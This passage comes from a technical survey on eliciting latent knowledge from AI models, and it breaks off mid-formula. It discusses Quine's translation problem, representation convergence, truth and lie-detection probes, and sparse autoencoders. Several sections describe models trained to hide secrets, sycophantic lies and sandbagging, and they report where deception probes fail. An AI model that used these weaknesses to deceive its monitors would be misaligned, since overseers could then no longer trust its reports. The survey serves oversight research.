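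The word "may" matters because real training is more likely to produce some results than others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's faulty labels and avoided some but not all of the faults. The theorem also covers only training that depends on the agent's behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on the agent's internals, which the theorem would not cover.

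### Quine's linguist

The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised a more radical doubt about translation in 1960. He imagined a linguist studying a language with no known relatives. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts", since these are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to decide which local word means "same". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) traces this conclusion to the premise that observable behavior is the only evidence of meaning and the claim that all such evidence together does not single out one translation.

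*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers trying to read a neural network to Quine's linguist. The comparison only partly fits the vault example. It doesn't matter to the diamond's owner whether a reporter means "diamond" or "undetached diamond parts", because both are in the vault or neither is. But the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers about whether the diamond is there at all. That question has a factual answer, which someone could find by opening the vault, but people lack this evidence when they need it.

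Quine had a second argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls the argument "from above". It starts from the idea that evidence never singles out one scientific theory. Quine inferred that two translation manuals could disagree about whole sentences and still fit all the evidence, because each could make up for the difference in how it translates other sentences. This is closer to the case of the reporter that passes every consistency check with a false story.

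Researchers can look inside a network, which Quine's linguist could not do with a speaker. Chalmers notes that the philosopher Donald Davidson, like Quine, let an interpreter use only behavior as evidence, while Lewis allowed more in the puzzle about Karl. Researchers can also change a network's internal state. They could edit the predictor's state so that it represents the diamond as gone while the predicted footage stays the same, and see whether the reporter changes its answer. A human simulator would not change its answer, because it uses only the actions and the footage.

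This would be a good test, but researchers must already know which part of the predictor's state represents the diamond to make the edit. This is Wentworth's problem of the first translation again. A random edit is easier to make but is weaker evidence, because a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers would also change its answers. Access to the internals removes Quine's restriction to behavior, but researchers still need a reliable starting point for the translation.

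### Whether models share human concepts

*Concept Alignment* (2024) argues, in response to Quine, that mutual understanding should rest on a shared conceptual structure and not just on the use of language. If people and models divide up the world in the same way, a translator has far fewer possibilities to consider. Wentworth has argued that they do, and calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, the concept of a tree summarizes a vast number of particles in a way that almost any learner would find useful, so different learners should arrive at it independently.

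The *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a similar claim about neural networks. It holds that as networks become more capable they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some train on images and others on text. One way to test this is to take $m$ images with captions. For each pair $i$, find the $k$ images that a vision model represents most similarly, then the $k$ captions that a language model represents most similarly, and count how many pairs appear in both sets:

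$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|N_k^{\text{vision}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{language}}(i)\right|$$

Unrelated models would score $k/(m-1)$ on average, or about 1% for $k = 10$ neighbors among $m = 1{,}000$ pairs. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models overlap more. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, including convergence with the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging toward.

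Other researchers doubt how much the models share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can look alike by chance. When samples are limited, extra dimensions raise the similarity scores of unrelated models. Extra layers also give researchers more pairs from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues measured the effect of chance by shuffling which image went with which caption. After they corrected for it, the trend in overall geometry largely disappeared. The models still matched in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart they are.

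This correction is now disputed too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers, either at middle depth or at the end, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges. They also attribute Koepke and colleagues' finding that neighbor overlap collapses on larger sets of images at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbors in a larger set are much closer, so overlap requires the models to match on finer distinctions.

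Models might also share their representation of the input without sharing what they do with it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from their common design.

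Even perfect agreement between models would not settle the philosophical question of what their internal states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the debate to the disjunction problem. If both models have a state that is active for real diamonds and also for perfect fakes, does that state represent "diamond" or "diamond or fake"?

Convergence would still help with ELK. If the predictor has something close to the human concept of where the diamond is, a direct translator can be very simple, and a penalty on complexity has a good chance of selecting it. But shared concepts don't rule out the human simulator. Even when the agent and the evaluator use exactly the same variables, as Friedl and colleagues' theorem assumes, the agent can learn to report what the evaluator would believe. The caption experiments also concern things that people can already describe. *Mesatranslation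 and Metatranslation* argues that translating from concepts richer than human ones is a separate and harder problem.

### Planted secrets

Recent experiments on eliciting knowledge plant the knowledge in a model so that researchers can check the answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fit a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An auditor, also a language model, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. In the most effective ones, the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which revealed the secret. These techniques didn't use the model's activations.

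Other methods do read activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" models, in which simple probes could recover the right answer from activations even when the model's output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) searches a model for internal features that seem to hold the relevant knowledge, intervenes on them to rule out chance correlations, and then uses them to extract the knowledge. It reports success in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

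Researchers can calculate scores like these only when they already have the answers. The tests can expose methods that fail, but they can't show whether a method that passes is reading the model's knowledge or has learned what a well-informed person would say, because the two agree on such questions.

Harris and colleagues tried to get a model to generalize beyond its evaluators. They trained a small model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. They deliberately used a flawed reward, which gave 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with it. Each prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model accepted wrong answers 22% of the time on average, compared with 48% for a model trained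 without labels. The results varied widely, and the method failed in three of nine training runs.

Anyone can check one-digit sums, so we can tell when this worked. In the vault, a label describing a perfect evaluator might produce a direct translator, or it might produce a simulation of an extremely careful person watching the same footage, who would still miss the perfect fake.

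## A direction for truth

The simplest reporter for the vault would be a single concept direction for truth. Someone could give the predictor the sentence "The diamond is in the room", measure the predictor's activation along that direction, and learn whether it represents the sentence as true. Researchers have looked for such a direction in language models since 2022. They have found directions that separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in one setting but fail in another, so much of the later work is about what these directions measure.

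### The linear representation hypothesis

The search relies on the linear representation hypothesis. As Elhage and colleagues popularized it in 2022, the hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers every feature a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction can't represent. The weak version is very hard to refute, because showing that it fails for one feature doesn't show that it fails for others. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and test dataset.

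The definition can matter a great deal. When researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello, the probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The network represented the board along directions, but the researchers' first labels, "black" and "white", did not match them.

Lee and colleagues also describe a definition by Park and colleagues that separates reading a concept from writing it. The first claim is that a linear probe can measure a concept such as gender, and the second is that adding a vector can change it, turning "king" into "queen". Park and colleagues proved that the two are linked under a suitable measure of angle, but only for the last layer, just before the model scores its next word, and a translator mostly needs earlier layers.

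### Two ways to find a direction

The difference-in-means method averages the activations for true statements, averages those for false statements, and subtracts the second average from the first. A linear probe instead learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that turn an activation $x$ into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels, usually by a standard method called logistic regression.

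The two methods can give different directions. Imagine a model whose activations consist of two numbers. It adds (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. It also adds (1, 1) if the statement is about Europe and (−1, −1) if it is about somewhere else.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, Europe | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| True, elsewhere | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
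| False, Europe | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| False, elsewhere | (−2, −1) | −4 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0). This is exactly how the model's activation changes when a false statement becomes true, but it makes a poor classifier because the two middle rows both score 0. Logistic regression would find (1, −1), which cancels out Europe's contribution and classifies every row correctly.

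The ranking of the two directions reverses when they are used for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement about Europe gives (2, 1), the activation of a true statement about Europe. Adding (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is true but halfway between Europe and elsewhere, an activation this model never produces. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used this kind of case to argue that the best direction for sorting examples may not be the one along which the model represents the concept.

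### Looking for truth without labels

Both methods need labeled statements, and in the vault nobody can supply the labels that matter. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS takes a set of yes–no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions, and the researchers record an activation for each. The two activations differ because they follow different words, and also because one of the answers is true. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to give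 each version a probability of being true, using the loss

$$L = \big(p(\text{yes}) - (1 - p(\text{no}))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(\text{yes}),\, p(\text{no})\big)^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term requires one of the probabilities to be near 0. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is

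$$(0.9 - 0.8)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$$

and the combined probability of "yes" is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85. A probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would also have a loss of 0.05. The loss therefore can't determine which end of the direction is "true", and Burns and colleagues simply counted whichever choice scored better in their tests.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model's activations stayed at about 83%. CCS therefore seemed able to find what a model knows even when its output is wrong.

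### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The argument for CCS assumed that few features other than truth would have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes–no property of the questions has it. For example, a probe could answer $p(\text{yes}) = 1$ and $p(\text{no}) = 0$ for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible.

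This proves only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the property, or training may not find a probe that does. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on several models, including Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They took movie reviews that CCS could sort into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by which word had been added.

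A more realistic version added an opinion, again chosen at random, from someone called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave her wrong answer for companies and the right one for everything else.

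Alice is a small version of the human simulator. Representing what different people believe would help a model predict the text they write, and a person's beliefs are roughly as consistent as the facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with more consistency checks to have the same problem.

They also found that CCS mostly agreed with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, regardless of consistency. CCS therefore seems to find whichever feature is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same criticism, that this feature need not be knowledge.

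### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark went back to labeled data, choosing simple statements that were clearly true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". They swapped activations between prompts and found that the activations at the end of a statement, including the one at the full stop, affected whether LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, then labeled the statement true or false. They looked for a truth direction in those activations.

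In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, so they must have learned something more general than arithmetic. Likelihood alone can't explain the results, even though true sentences are often more predictable than false ones. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where likelier statements tended to be false. For example, "France" is the most likely word to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false.

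Probes did not always transfer this well. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but the two directions lined up in the 70-billion-parameter model. Training on statements together with their opposites improved the probes, probably because a feature such as "these two words belong together" correlates with truth in one half of the data and with falsehood in the other, so it cancels out.

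They then tested the directions by steering. They gave the model two labeled examples followed by a new Spanish translation, added the direction to the activations at the end of that sentence, and measured $D$, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

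A value of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones.

| Data used to find the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
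| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference in means was better in every row, as the toy example would suggest. The direction for likely text, in the last row, contains no information about which statements are true, yet it steered the model's answers about as well as some of the truth directions. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish dataset. Steering shows that a direction affects the answer, but not that "true" is the right English name for it. The statements they used also don't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

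In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why a model would have a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict the next words better if it tracks which kind of text it is processing. When they trained a one-layer model on such data, it first memorized individual facts and later developed a linear separation between true and false. If this explanation is right, the direction might represent the reliability of the text as much as the truth of a sentence.

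### Newer models and other kinds of lie

An auditor would mainly use such a probe to catch a model lying. Researchers usually score lie detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means every lie scores lower than every honest answer. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on honest and deceptive instructions and reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception.

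Later tests had more mixed results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that making a true statement broke the instruction.

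Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task). In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the best probe on one new dataset scored 0.992 and the best on another only 0.706. In the first dataset, as in the training data, the system prompt alone determined whether an answer was deceptive, while in the second the content of the answer did.

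Ying and colleagues argue that such failures don't mean models have several unrelated notions of truth, because a single probe trained on all their datasets did well on all of them. They conclude that general and specialized directions exist side by side, and that a probe trained on one dataset finds a mixture of the two. Yoo and Skapars give similar evidence. They split the activations into 100 components and found that 8 to 15 were enough for a probe trained on role-play to transfer well, but they needed labeled examples from the new dataset to pick them. When a language model instead chose components from their English descriptions, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading test but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

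So a general direction probably exists for the lies people have collected, but nobody knows whether it covers other kinds. The detectors are also less useful than an AUROC of 0.9 may suggest, since an auditor can't investigate thousands of false alarms. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared six detectors on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

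### What a probe needs to beat

A high score can come from the probe, from the data or from the model, and researchers use different controls to tell these apart.

A linear probe on an activation with 8,192 numbers can usually fit any labeling of a thousand examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which researchers train the same probe on arbitrary labels and trust its score on the real labels only to the extent that it exceeds its score on the arbitrary ones. Researchers also run the probe on a network with random weights for comparison. Some advise using the simplest probe, but others want the most powerful one because a weak probe underestimates how much information the activations contain, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes.

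**Correlated features.** One dataset in Al Zami and colleagues' study contains lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials, and few honest answers were. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations, and random directions scored as high as 0.926. The researchers therefore compared only replies with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." On these, directions built from honest and deceptive role-play scored about 0.72, no better than the best random directions (0.733).

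They also built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. It scored 0.793. This approach beat random directions clearly on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but did not beat them on the fourth.

If two properties always match in a probe's training data, the probe may learn the wrong one and give reversed answers when they differ. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be measuring either. This probe scored 0.006 for truth on a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still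 there, although the first score might suggest that the model had hidden it or stopped representing it. The second probe had more training examples, including labeled lies, and may only have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt, so its score doesn't show what the model believed.

**Held-out domains.** Testing a probe on new examples of the same kind doesn't reveal this problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu found two probes that were both perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

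Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along their truth directions while it judged answers to factual questions. Most of the specialized directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring even though the model doesn't use it to produce answers. A report based on such a direction would describe information in the activation, but not what causes the output.

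### Running the probe backwards

Correlated features are a problem for any method that starts with an activation and predicts one property. If a probe recovers a word's grammatical category, it may have recognized the word and inferred the category from that. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their "encoding probe" takes a list of known features and predicts the activation. They then remove one feature, train the probe again, and see how much worse the prediction becomes. In terms of the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation, the contribution of feature $k$ is

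$$\Delta_k = \text{FVE}(\text{all features}) - \text{FVE}(\text{all features except } k)$$

If words and grammar together explain 60% of the variance, and words alone also explain 60%, then grammar adds nothing, even if an ordinary probe can easily recover it. In BERT, a language model from 2018, removing grammar made the prediction worse even when the word features stayed in, so BERT's activations contain grammatical information beyond what the words supply. The words still contributed more than the grammar.

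The method can also show that an easily decoded property is a minor part of the activation. Shen and colleagues trained a speech model to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still recover speech sounds from its last layers, but removing those sounds from the encoding probe's features hardly affected its reconstruction of the activations. Removing the speaker's identity instead left almost all the variance unexplained.

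The study didn't apply the method to truth or to a large modern model. Applying it to truth would require a list of everything that might be correlated with truth, and the method can't separate truth from a feature missing from the list. A large contribution also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature.

### One graded term

A truth direction that passed all these tests would give a low score at the end of "Tokyo is in Japan and Hanoi is in Poland". The score wouldn't indicate which half is false, or even that the sentence is about cities. People know which statement the score applies to only because they wrote it. A translator that used this direction could attach "the model represents this as false" to a sentence someone supplied, but couldn't produce the sentence.

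Researchers can get more terms by learning large dictionaries of directions, or by finding directions tied to words in the model's vocabulary. But the meaning may depend on how the terms combine. In Jayabahu's game, suppose one direction shows whether the listener is an ally, and another shows which answer the model should give. The secret bit equals the answer if the listener is an ally, and the opposite if the listener is a rival. No weighted sum of the two scores gives the bit in all four cases. Someone who had both scores would still need to know the rule of the game to work out the bit.

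## Sparse features with English labels

A single direction in activation space can be translated into only one term, so describing a whole activation would require a direction for everything the model might represent. Nobody can list all of those directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a list, called a dictionary, from the activations. Each entry is a direction called a feature, and someone later gives it a short English label. To translate an activation, one looks up which features it contains and reads their labels.

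### More concepts than numbers

Researchers adopted these dictionaries because the models' own neurons seemed uninterpretable. A neuron is an intermediate number computed in the MLP half of a layer. The layer multiplies each neuron's value by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous one in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

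The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, published in the company's online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, started from this hypothesis and the linear representation hypothesis.

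Two numbers, for example, have room for three directions if these point as far apart as possible:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

If only the first concept is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The readings along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and treating negative readings as "absent" gives the right answer. If the second concept is also present at strength 2, the activation becomes (1, 1.73) and the readings are 1, 1 and −2, so both concepts seem half as strong as they are. With all three present at strength 2, the activation is (0, 0) and all three readings are 0. Overlapping directions therefore work only if few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for text, since most sentences have nothing to do with most topics.

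### Rebuilding an activation from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder first computes a strength for every feature and then adds the features up again. If $x$ is the activation, $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, then

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is a constant vector $b$, called the bias, plus the sum of each feature's strength times its direction. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to minimize

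$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over a large number of activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength, which pushes most strengths to exactly 0. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on a typical token.

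The earlier toy activation, (3, 1, 2), shows what the penalty does. Its three directions were collapse, Russian names and bridges, at strengths 2, 1 and 2. Rescaling the directions to length 1 turns these strengths into 2.83, 1.41 and 2. A dictionary with these three entries rebuilds the activation perfectly, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ its loss is 0.1 × 6.24, or about 0.62. But there is a cheaper dictionary. Give it one entry for collapsed bridges, in the direction (1, 1, 1), and keep the one for Russian names:

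$$(3, 1, 2) = 2\cdot(1, 1, 1) + 1\cdot(1, -1, 0)$$

This is also a perfect reconstruction, now with strengths of 3.46 and 1.41 and a loss of about 0.49. If collapsed bridges are common in the training text, training encourages the autoencoder to learn this entry, even though the imaginary model holds collapse and bridges as separate concepts. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training doesn't reward readable entries either. The loss would be just as low if no one could understand any of them.

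### Where the labels come from

The labels come from a separate procedure, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2. A language model reads the passages in which a neuron is most active and writes a short description of what they share. Another model uses only this description to predict how active the neuron will be at each token of some further text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, so a score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly. Bricken and colleagues later used the same procedure for features.

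Others have improved on each step. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, generated 20 descriptions for each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and kept the one that let a specially trained model predict the neuron's activity most accurately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons before describing them. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

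That number depends heavily on which inactive passages are used in the test. Suppose a feature is active only for collapsed bridges, but its label is "bridges". A judge uses the label to separate 100 passages that activate the feature from 100 random ones, one of which mentions an ordinary bridge. It gets 199 out of 200 right. If all the inactive passages were about ordinary bridges, it would get 100 out of 200, no better than guessing. Bills and colleagues acknowledged the general problem that a label can score well by describing something correlated with what a neuron does, and that such a label may fail on different text.

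Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test. They switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activity that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. At least for strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. In this test, an error in the description counts for more if the model containing the neuron relies on the activity that the description gets wrong.

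Labels of this kind still describe when a neuron is active, not what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention John.

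Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the features got labels that scored about as well as those from trained models. This may be because text already consists of many sparse, overlapping patterns, which a random network largely preserves, or because the random network creates or amplifies the overlap. Either way, a dictionary whose labels score well may describe the input text rather than anything the model inferred from it.

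### What the dictionary misses

The features never add up exactly to the activation. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they explained at least 65% of the variance, and the rest has no label. To see how much the missing part matters, researchers replace the original activation with the rebuilt one and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually makes a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is for one autoencoder at one layer, and studying how features in different layers interact requires several autoencoders.

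Bushnaq thought the usual way of reporting results hid the problem. A rise in prediction loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take far more computing power than the early ones. A dictionary could miss half of the model's features, or nine tenths, and still raise the loss only slightly. Leo Gao, who works on sparse autoencoders, mostly agreed, but replied that reconstruction is only one measure of quality and that another is how well people can explain the features. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it hard to convert loss into computing power reliably, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway.

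The entries depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' smaller dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, for digits and for data that encodes ordinary text. All four are reasonable entries, and the method doesn't identify which level of detail the model itself uses.

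Features can also absorb each other. David Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" but didn't activate on some S words, such as "short". The dictionary had a separate feature for "short" whose direction already included "starts with S", so activating both would have increased the sparsity penalty. When a deception feature is inactive, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the activation contains nothing about deception, because a narrower feature may have absorbed that case.

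Running the same procedure twice also produces different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. Both dictionaries might still divide up the same activations in usable ways, but it is hard to maintain that the entries are the model's own concepts if most of them change with the starting values.

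### Simpler tools on the same tasks

In 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with older methods. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets, using either raw activations or feature strengths as input. The features gave no consistent advantage, even with very few examples or wrong labels, where a good set of features ought to help. Wu and colleagues tested methods for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Difference in means beat sparse autoencoders at detection, and prompting worked best for steering. A team at Google DeepMind announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders after similarly disappointing results in detecting harmful requests.

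Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that these tasks all start from a concept someone has already named and collected examples of. A probe for deception, for instance, will always need examples of deception. Peng and colleagues argued that sparse autoencoders are for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, and that losing to a probe on known concepts is little evidence of how well they do this. The reply is fair, and discovery is what an auditor most needs. But discovery is much harder to score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that dictionaries have unpredictable gaps in the concepts they cover.

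### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Researchers can also test a label by replacing the feature, without predicting when it is active. If a feature means Texas, replacing it with one that means California should change the result of any computation that depends on the state.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model might go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. To find out, they drew an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another on this prompt. The graph had a feature for Texas between the question and the answer. When they suppressed this feature and put in the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

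Šekrst and Geld treat this as the standard for explanations because the test is independent of the explanation. Anyone who knows where Dallas is could have written the label "Texas" without examining the model. The answer "Sacramento" had to come from the model itself, and if the model had been going straight from Dallas to Austin, exchanging the features should have had some other effect or none.

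But the features in the graph came from a cross-layer transcoder rather than from Claude itself. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate the outputs of a model's MLPs using sparse features. It can match those outputs through different computations, so the graph primarily explains the substitute. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the intervention partly makes up for this, because the researchers measured its effect in the real model, and a bad substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear there. They also note that each graph took a great deal of human work, while people use the production model billions of times a day.

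Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether the substitute was necessary. They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that account for a behavior, made out of the model's own neurons. One of their tests used unfinished sentences such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". They replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

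$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

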